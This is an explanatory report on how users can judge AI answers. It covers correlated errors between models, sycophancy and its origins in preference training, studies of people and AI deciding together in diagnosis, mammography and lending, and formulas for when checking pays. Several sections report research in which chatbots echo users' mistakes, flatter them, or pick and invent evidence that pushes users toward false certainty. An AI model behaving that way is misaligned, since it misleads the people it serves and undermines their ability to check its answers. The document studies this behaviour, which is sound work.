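On questions with two options, a user who is right 30% of the time and keeps the system that agrees with her most will keep the worse one. People can easily do worse than a coin toss on questions with a tempting wrong answer, and these are the questions on which they most need help. With two options, the user must be right more than 50% of the time for agreement to favour the better system. With more options and evenly spread errors, this threshold is lower. For four options it is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. It moves back towards 50% when nearly everyone who errs picks the same wrong option.

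Developers often use one language model to mark another's answers, which creates a similar problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a judge that treats its own answers as correct overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates more accurate ones. It rejects right answers to questions it got wrong, and it accepts wrong answers that match its own.

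The formula can also show when agreement is suspiciously high. A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an independent system on at most 70% of questions, even if the system is perfect. The half-echoing system in the example agrees with her on 81%, which should make her suspect that it is echoing her or sharing her mistakes. But she won't find 81% suspicious if she believes she is right 95% of the time.

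### Sharing the same mistakes

A user and a system can make the same mistake without either copying the other. They may have learned a popular myth from the same sources, or the user's question may leave out something she overlooked. If the woman asks "Is this flu?" and doesn't mention her trip to the tropics, the chatbot has the same incomplete information that misled her. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites research on a similar habit in web searches. People who suspect that caffeine is harmful search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and the results seem to confirm their suspicion.

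Some questions are also harder for everyone, so even programmers who never speak to each other can make mistakes on the same difficult cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a classic 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

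Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard. The user is right on 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, and the system is right on 98% and 62%. Their overall accuracies are still 70% and 80%. Even if their errors are independent within each half, a shared answer is now right 85% of the time overall. That figure overstates how reliable agreement is on the hard questions, where a shared answer is right only 57% of the time (0.279 / 0.488).

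*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) shows the same pattern in medical questions. On three standard tests, all eight AI-generated answers agreed on 55–59% of questions, and 13–22% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder test, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the system to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Giving it documents with evidence against its answer changed 14–26.5% of the wrong ones and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones. New evidence was therefore a better test of a unanimous answer than an instruction to doubt it, though most of the wrong answers didn't change in either case.

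Different models also make correlated errors, so asking several of them helps less than a user might hope. In one of Kim and colleagues' datasets, 71 models answered four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% we would expect if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

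Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated what this costs. Their ten AI judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts n correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5

The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, for people as well as models, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

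Choosing models from different companies makes their agreement stronger evidence, but by less than one might expect. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how alike 38 models write by how far a compression program could exploit patterns common to their writing. Even the pairs that wrote least alike shared wrong answers more than chance would predict, though the excess was about half that of the pairs that wrote most alike.

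Taking a vote doesn't remove shared errors either. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because a user may not know in advance which model is best. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. But when every model gives the same wrong answer, no voting method can reveal the mistake. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability of this happening the "shared-error floor".

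Agreement between a person and a model seems to be better evidence than agreement between two models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI answers to 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether a planned action is unsafe. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two models. If the correlation between the 70% accurate user and the 80% accurate system were 0.41, both would be wrong on about 13.5% of questions instead of 6%, and a shared answer would be right 82% of the time instead of 90%. When they disagreed, the user would be right only 28% of the time, down from 37%. Shared errors therefore make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. Unlike random echoing, they also make disagreement stronger evidence that the system is right, because fewer of its mistakes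 are ones the user would have avoided.

People and models may resemble each other more in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in a simple problem could cause both to make mistakes. It also found that on many types of problem, models' answers matched people's answers about as closely as people's answers matched each other.

Correlated errors matter less when both sources are very accurate. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example in which a hospital finds that a clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases, a model in 7.5%, and both in 1.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only 0.71% of cases. Even if they give the same wrong diagnosis every time both are wrong, a shared diagnosis is still right about 98% of the time. But the correlation roughly doubles the chance that a shared diagnosis is wrong, from 0.8% to 1.7%.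 The hospital should care about that increase if the shared mistakes are mostly missed emergencies.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy is a system's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement with a true claim and from exaggerated praise. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a false claim even though it gives the right answer when asked neutrally. A chatbot can praise a user lavishly while correcting her, or confirm her mistake without praise.

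A user's disagreement is some evidence that a system's answer is wrong, so changing the answer isn't always sycophantic. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes factual sycophancy as giving a user's belief more weight than it deserves as evidence. For example, a system that is right 80% of the time should normally keep its answer when a user who is right 70% of the time disagrees, but it should defer to a specialist who is right 90% of the time. Deferring makes its answers to the specialist more accurate, but it will then always agree with her, so she can't use its agreement to check her answers.

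Language models learn some of their sycophancy from people's approval. Developers show human raters pairs of replies and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce replies that score highly. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

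Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of each reply grows in proportion to

e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that a model initially agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its replies, and that agreeing replies score one point higher than correcting ones. With β = 1, the share of agreeing replies rises to 54%, and with β = 2 to 76%. If agreeing replies scored one point lower, it would fall to 14% with β = 1. Training therefore amplifies whatever the reward model favours, and more training makes a biased reward do more damage.

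Shapira and colleagues tested real reward models on prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on about 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers had a model generate several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose with the number of replies on these prompts and fell on the others. Training a model to win approval therefore encourages flattery on a large minority of questions about which users are mistaken, but not on all of them.

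A rater who shares the user's misconception may prefer the reply that agrees with it because she thinks it is true, not because she wants flattery. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, though they didn't test this. If they are right, some sycophancy begins because raters share users' mistakes.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how far one model, GPT-5.4-mini, went along with users by default and under different instructions. On questions with two possible answers, where a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time, the default version matched it 72–80% of the time. Under the simple model of echoing, this implies an echo rate of about 43–60%, so the invented system that echoes half the time is plausible for questions of opinion. A single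 challenge or suggestion on a factual question had a smaller effect. Even the version told to agree as much as possible changed right answers to wrong ones only 10–15% of the time.

Repeated pressure had a larger effect. After a simulated user had argued for a wrong answer over several turns, the default version was right 59.6% of the time, the version instructed to put accuracy first 81.9%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%. Yet all the versions scored between 53% and 55% on a general knowledge test whose questions didn't include a user's opinion, so we can't tell from such a test how a model will behave with a user who has already made up her mind.

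### Effects on users' trust and certainty

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In its three experiments, 2,405 participants considered conflicts with other people and received replies from either a sycophantic model or a critical but polite one. The sycophantic replies made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) notes that participants also found these replies more trustworthy and were more likely to say they would return to the model for advice.

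Naveed and Fain found a similar preference when 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of their versions. On a five-point scale, participants trusted the default version more than the accuracy-first one, with average ratings of 4.26 and 3.73. They lost confidence in their opinion in 3.6% of discussions with the default version and 13.9% with the accuracy-first one. But average confidence rose by similar amounts with every version, and the openly sycophantic versions were no more popular than the default. The accuracy-first version may also have sounded colder, so it is unclear whether people disliked its disagreement or its manner.

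Batista and Griffiths tested whether a chatbot could make people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. They asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was "three even numbers", but many people think of a narrower one, such as "numbers that go up by two". After each guess, the chatbot offered another sequence that fitted the rule. With the default chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With random sequences of even numbers, 29.5% found it, and confidence fell by 56.8 points.

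Most people in both groups were wrong, so the fall in confidence was an improvement. The default chatbot's examples tended to fit what people already thought, and someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" can't discover the mistake from 8-10-12. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more than flattery. When a chatbot was instructed to make people feel clever, but not told which sequences to show, 11.8% of people found the rule, slightly more than with the default chatbot.

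None of these experiments had a group without a chatbot, so they can't show whether people would have been better off not asking one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included such a group. Its 1,500 participants made decisions in tasks ranging from investing money to forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, and was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already favoured.

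The default chatbot moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, it raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations and confidence by 0.14. A more sycophantic version had a weaker moderating effect, but even this version didn't make people more extreme than those who had no chatbot. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable than the default.

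This result fits the echoing calculation. A user who always follows the system that echoes her answer half the time will be right in 75% of cases, compared with 70% on her own and 80% with a system that never echoes. Sycophantic advice can therefore be worse than it should be but still better than no advice. The danger is greatest when the user firmly holds a false belief and the system adds little except approval.

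### Can users discount a known flatterer?

Suppose a user is 70% confident in an answer and asks a system about it three times, in different words. The system always echoes her view, so it agrees each time. If she treats the replies as three independent opinions from a source that is right 80% of the time, she will raise her confidence to 99.3%. Her arithmetic is correct, but the system would have agreed even if she were wrong, so she is still only 70% likely to be right.

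In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated longer conversations of this kind. The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and updates her beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks real evidence at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents whatever best supports what she has just said. If she correctly assumes that the chatbot is impartial, she almost never becomes 99% sure of the false claim. If she assumes this but the chatbot is always sycophantic, she becomes that sure in half of the conversations, because it reinforces whichever opinion she voiced first.

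Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence helps, but a chatbot that says only true things can still mislead her by leaving out the facts that count against her opinion.

Users may be able to learn to discount a flatterer, as people do with a colleague who praises everything. Chandra and colleagues tested this with a user who knows how sycophantic chatbots behave and estimates during the conversation how sycophantic hers is. She reached false certainty much less often. When the chatbot could invent evidence, her risk was highest at moderate levels of sycophancy and fell once it was sycophantic in 60% of rounds or more, because she noticed the pattern. Sycophancy was harder for her to detect when the chatbot only chose which truths to tell her.

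The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. Suppose someone starts out thinking a false claim is as likely to be true as false, and has accurate beliefs about how chatbots behave. Her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the claim is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. If it were higher, more than 1% of the claims she was 99% sure of would be false. So discounting works well for an ideal reasoner, though not perfectly. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk can affect many people when a billion use chatbots.

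Real users are in a weaker position because they first have to notice the flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic and balanced replies as equally neutral. Suspicion is not always enough, either. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots and carried on even after they came to suspect that the chatbots were flattering them.

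Discounting also can't recover the information lost to echoing. A user who knows that her system echoes her half the time is right to be 78% confident in a shared answer, but with an independent system she could have been 90% confident. She can recover some of this information by asking before she reveals her own view. Amoei and colleagues report an analysis of 58 cases from *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) in which doctors and an AI model each listed possible diagnoses. The model repeated all of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the doctor, but its list included all of them in only 3% when it answered first.

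## Do people working with AI decide better than AI alone?

A person who has the final say over an AI system's output can correct its mistakes but can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would break parole, with those of simple formulas. In nearly all of about 20 studies, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 such comparisons in a meta-analysis. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians did substantially better in only 6–16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

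Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose the formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but his doctor knows that he has just broken his leg. The doctor should ignore the formula because it has no information about the leg.

However, people tend to see exceptions where there are none. In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who could overrule a formula did so too often. Suppose a formula answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and in two of its ten errors a doctor knows a decisive fact that the formula lacks. If she overrules it only in those two cases, the score rises to 92. If she also overrules it in eight other cases that seem special to her, and the formula was right in seven of them, the score falls to 86.

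### Comparing combinations with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

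The combinations did much better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (margin of error from 0.07 to 0.39). That would be about two points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. Combining the two lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better alone, but raised it by 0.46 when people were better alone.

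One set of experiments shows both results. It used AI systems of equal accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. We can estimate how well people decided if we assume that they and the AI make independent errors, and that the final answer is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. For the hotel reviews, exactly one of them would be right in 48% of cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, people must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases, compared with 69% of those cases if they had always followed the AI. For the birds, people must have chosen the right answer in about 86% of such cases, compared with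 61% if they had always kept their own answer.

So combinations fail mainly because people can't tell which AI answers are wrong. The task also gets harder as the AI improves. The next table uses the same assumptions for a person who is right 70% of the time:

| AI's accuracy | At least one of them is right | When only one is right, how often it is the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 92.5% | 56% |
| 90% | 97.0% | 79% |
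| 97% | 99.1% | 93% |

To improve on the 97% accurate system, she must choose correctly in more than 93% of the cases where only one of them is right. Even if she always chose correctly, she would gain only about two percentage points. She may also pay less attention. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a model of work such as recruiting. In this model, a better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, so the combined result can get worse as the AI improves.

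*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss in the meta-analysis disappears if one counts only studies from 2022 and 2023. But an update from October 2026 suggests that the problem has not faded. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and analyse experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agents included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier meta-analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, this time by 0.35.

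Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The agents could also have misread some papers, although a second AI system, from a different company, checked the figures from 30 of them and found no errors. In the earlier analysis, showing people an explanation with the AI's answer made no significant difference. In the update, people gained more in experiments where the AI explained its answers, but those experiments differed from the others in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the explanations caused the larger gain.

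### Doctors, AI and both together

Trials with doctors show the same pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with access to it scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

In such comparisons, a chatbot working alone usually gets the whole case, while doctors using one choose what to type. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined doctors' conversations with chatbots in two trials. Some doctors pasted in the entire case and others typed short queries, but no approach was associated with higher scores. This suggests that incomplete questions don't explain most of the gap, and that doctors may have had the right answer on the screen without recognising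 it.

Everett and colleagues tried to help clinicians use their disagreements with AI. In their trial, a clinician and an AI system each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%. The differences between the AI alone and the clinicians working with it weren't statistically significant, so the clinicians may not have lowered accuracy much, but there is no sign that they improved it.

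Written cases favour the AI in one respect, because everything relevant is on the page and the doctor has no chance to notice that a patient is limping or seems afraid of her husband. These trials therefore test whether doctors can improve on an AI system that has the same information, but they provide little evidence about what doctors add when they know more than the AI.

Doctors gained much more in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google study. Nine primary care doctors wrote plans for 200 invented patients, then could revise them after seeing a recommendation from the model Gemini 3 Flash. The share of plans that followed medical guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. On cases that would normally go to a specialist, it doubled from 30.2% to 60.4%. The AI's advice moved 25.5% of plans into a better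 category and 3.0% into a worse one.

On a larger set of 3,200 similar cases, seven Gemini models working alone scored between 71.6% and 83.1%. The doctors with AI therefore did about as well as the weakest of these models, though the cases weren't the same. The scoring may also have favoured the AI, because another Gemini model graded the plans and the researchers had calibrated it on AI-written plans, which tend to be exhaustive. Doctors write short notes and often leave tests for a later visit, so some of their omissions may have been sensible.

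Better treatment plans also don't guarantee better results for patients. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite a randomised trial in primary care clinics where AI assistance improved treatment plans but didn't significantly reduce the number of treatments that had failed after 14 days.

### What the Swedish mammography trial tested

The largest trial of medical AI in everyday use involved about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

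| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The programme found more cancers without more false alarms, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The last row matters because extra detections are less useful if they are mostly harmless cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer cancers between screenings, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not much worse, but did not show that it was better.

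The trial is strong evidence for this way of combining radiologists and AI. But it can't show whether the combination was better than AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The radiologists may have caught many of the AI's mistakes, or they may have dismissed cancers it had found. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI sorting the mammograms from the effect of it helping radiologists read them, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

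*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system alone on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI detected 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram. The AI correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women and the human reader 95.2%, so the AI would have raised about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. The comparison is with only one reader, whereas the British programme uses two, with a further review when they disagree.

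Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied that review in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. Using records of 50,000 women, they replaced the second human reader with the same Google system and asked pairs of specialists to settle the disputed cases. Overall, this was about as accurate as using two human readers, and the researchers estimated it would take 40% less reading time.

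Before the review, either the AI or the human reader had flagged about a third of the cancers that later appeared between screenings or at the next one. After the review, fewer than one in ten were still flagged. The specialists had overruled the AI on 93 women who turned out to have cancer. They often had a reason, since the AI hadn't marked the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known.

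Compared with recalling every woman whom either reader had flagged, the review also spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall, but it missed about 117 more cancers, or one for every 33 false alarms it removed. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a later diagnosis does. If the specialists had been able to tell which of the AI's alarms were real, though, they could have removed most of the false ones without missing so many cancers.

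### Loan officers who know something the AI doesn't

Loan officers can interview borrowers, so they may learn things that aren't in an AI system's data. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that a Chinese company made to small businesses in 2024. An AI system used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. A loan officer then met online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee handling the application, and made the final decision.

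The average profit on a loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan if the company had followed the AI. Officers added more value when their notes mentioned things like support from the borrower's family or an explanation for a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from their home town, and when the officers were probably tired, such as at peak hours. In about 43% of cases, their changes made the loan less profitable.

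The average gain is uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened under the AI's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have defaulted equally often. The officers also approved larger loans at lower interest rates, and most of the difference in profit came from loan size. Part of the gain may therefore have come from the officers' willingness to lend more, which the company could have built into the AI.

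More direct evidence comes from *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications and made better decisions jointly than either did alone. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu says the algorithm was already very accurate, and the gains came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Evaluators did best when they overruled it because its reasons seemed to contradict each other, but decisions got worse when they overruled it too often.

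### When a person can add something

The loan studies suggest that private information helps, but people don't always use it well. According to *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, and to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. Suppose the professor's doctor always takes the midpoint. On an ordinary evening, she guesses 60% and the formula gives 90%, so she ends up at 75% and makes a good forecast worse. When he breaks his leg, she guesses 0% but the formula still gives 90%, so she ends up at 45%, which is far too high.

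As one remedy, *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for what only they know, instead of asking for their own forecast. On most evenings the doctor would answer "not at all". The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this makes the final forecasts more accurate because less of people's random error gets into them.

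A user can also tell a chatbot what she knows. Meehl's formula had no place to enter a broken leg, but the woman with the fever can type that she has just been to the tropics and ask again. She may contribute more by supplying the fact than by deciding how much it matters. This works only if she realises the fact is relevant and can put it into words, which is easier for a trip than for a vague impression that a borrower is lying.

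People and AI can also do well together when they have the same information but make different kinds of error. In the British study of past mammograms, human readers had missed the cancers that appeared between screenings, and the AI detected a quarter of them. The quiz players, who did far better with AI teammates than on their own, also had the advantage that they could recognise the answers to many of the questions once they saw them.

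Even if people can't tell which of an AI's answers are wrong, they may still be able to tell in advance which cases suit the AI and which suit a person. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 cases. On the 800 routine ones, the AI is right 98% of the time and a doctor 90%. On the 200 unusual ones, the AI is right 60% of the time and the doctor 85%.

| Who decides | Routine cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
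|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 784 | 120 | 904 |
| Doctor alone | 720 | 170 | 890 |
| AI for routine cases, doctor for unusual ones | 784 | 170 | 954 |

Even if the sorting sends a fifth of each group to the wrong place, the clinic still gets about 931 cases right. But the sorting must use something the clinic knows beforehand, such as the patient's age or the AI's confidence, and somebody has to test whether this predicts whether the person or the AI will be right.

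Researchers have tried this with mammograms. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes arrangements in which the AI clears the 20% to 70% of cases with the lowest risk and radiologists read the rest. Unlike in the Swedish trial, no person sees the cleared mammograms. Few experiments outside medicine have tested such a division. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 update, combinations of people and AI with some division of labour did better than those without.

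### How quickly the results age

Most of these results are about systems that newer ones have replaced. The Swedish trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022, but its final results came out in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the trial, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the figure hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. A hospital that installs the new version can't assume it will repeat the trial's results or improve on all of them.

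*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers work published up to 2025, is partly out of date. It says that every trial still has to report on cancers found between screenings, but the Swedish trial has now done so. The review also concludes that there isn't enough evidence to let AI replace radiologists entirely. The Swedish results don't change that, because the trial didn't test full replacement.

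Chatbots change quickly. Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In Bergamaschi and colleagues' study, doctors saw advice from Gemini 3 Flash, but the researchers graded the doctors' plans with the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the advising model was out of date before the paper appeared. The newer model scored 84.6% alone on the larger set of cases when it could search the web and combine several drafts.

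Newer models would probably help the doctors more, but they also make fewer mistakes for a doctor to correct. People may keep an advantage for longer when they have information the AI lacks, though not indefinitely. The Chinese lender's officers had such information partly because they spoke to the borrowers, but the company could give a later system transcripts of those interviews.

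## How can a user work out whether to hand over a decision?

Checking an AI judgment is worthwhile when the check costs less than the harm a user can expect it to prevent. To compare the two, she needs estimates of five things:

- a, the system's accuracy on this kind of case
- L, the loss from a wrong result
- c, the cost of checking, including her time
- d, the chance that a check catches and corrects a wrong answer
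- f, the chance that a check overturns a right answer.

If she accepts the answer unchecked, she loses L whenever it is wrong, so her expected cost is

(1 − a)L

If she checks, she pays c, still suffers from the errors she misses, and adds some errors of her own:

c + (1 − a)(1 − d)L + afL

Checking therefore pays only if

c < [(1 − a)d − af]L

The bracket is the share of cases that checking corrects minus the share it makes wrong. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time and she catches 40% of its errors. If she also overturns 2% of its right answers, the bracket is (0.05 × 0.4) − (0.95 × 0.02) = 0.001. If a wrong result costs $1,000, the check is worth at most $1. If she overturns only 0.5% of right answers, the bracket is about 0.015, and the check is worth about $15.

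The first check is nearly worthless because the system makes so few errors that her corrections barely outnumber the right answers she overturns. In 1,000 cases, she sees 50 wrong answers and corrects 20 of them, but she also sees 950 right answers and overturns 19, for a net gain of one correct answer.

A check improves accuracy only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). With an 80% accurate system, she must be more than 4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. With a 95% accurate system the ratio must be more than 19, and with a 99% accurate system more than 99. Checks that improved accuracy last year can therefore reduce it after an upgrade, even if she checks as well as before. She may also check less well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

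### Deciding without the system

She can also ignore the system and answer the question herself. If she is right with probability u and the work costs her h, her expected cost is

h + (1 − u)L

Solving a problem herself can be better for a user than accepting the system's answer only if she is more accurate than the system on that kind of problem. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) uses this choice between accepting an answer and putting in the effort to solve the problem to argue that the most accurate system isn't always the most useful. If a user will always do the hard cases herself, improving the system on those cases doesn't help her, while a small improvement on the cases where she accepts its answer helps her a lot.

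*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models all three options and illustrates them with records of one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. A reading counted as right only if it matched experts' labels on all 14 possible findings. The clinician got 17 right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician got 15 after seeing the AI's output. Huang and colleagues infer that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors. The true figure could be higher, because their model leaves out the chance of overturning a right answer. A clinician who corrected five errors and overturned four right answers would also get 15.

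Reading with the AI took about two-thirds as long as reading alone. It gave only one more right answer than accepting the AI's output, while reading alone gave three more. On these figures, reading with the AI to check its output is never the best option. The clinician should work alone if three more right answers are worth the time, and otherwise accept the AI's output. With only 38 cases, differences this small could easily be due to chance, but the same comparison is worth making wherever checking takes almost as long as doing the job.

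### Estimating accuracy from 20 questions

A user rarely knows how likely the AI is to be right about her particular question. Published accuracy figures are averages over questions that may be unlike hers, but she can run a small test. Suppose she wants help with tax. She collects 20 questions that an accountant has already settled, with about the same share of hard ones as she expects to face, and asks each in a new conversation without hinting at the answer. The questions should come from different people's returns. If they all concern the same return, one misunderstanding could make most of the answers wrong, and she would learn less than she would from 20 unrelated questions.

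Suppose the system gets 19 right. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the textbook margin of error is usually too narrow for tests this small. Here it would run from 85% to an impossible 105%, and if the system had got all 20 right, it would have shrunk to nothing. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval. For a share p of right answers out of n, its ends are

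[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 20, it runs from 76% to 99%. More questions narrow it slowly: 95 right out of 100 gives 89% to 98%.

That range is wide enough to change the decision. With $1,000 at stake, the user who catches 40% of errors and overturns 2% of right answers has a check worth up to $81 if the system's accuracy is 76%. If its accuracy is 99%, checking loses her $16 on average, even if the check itself costs nothing.

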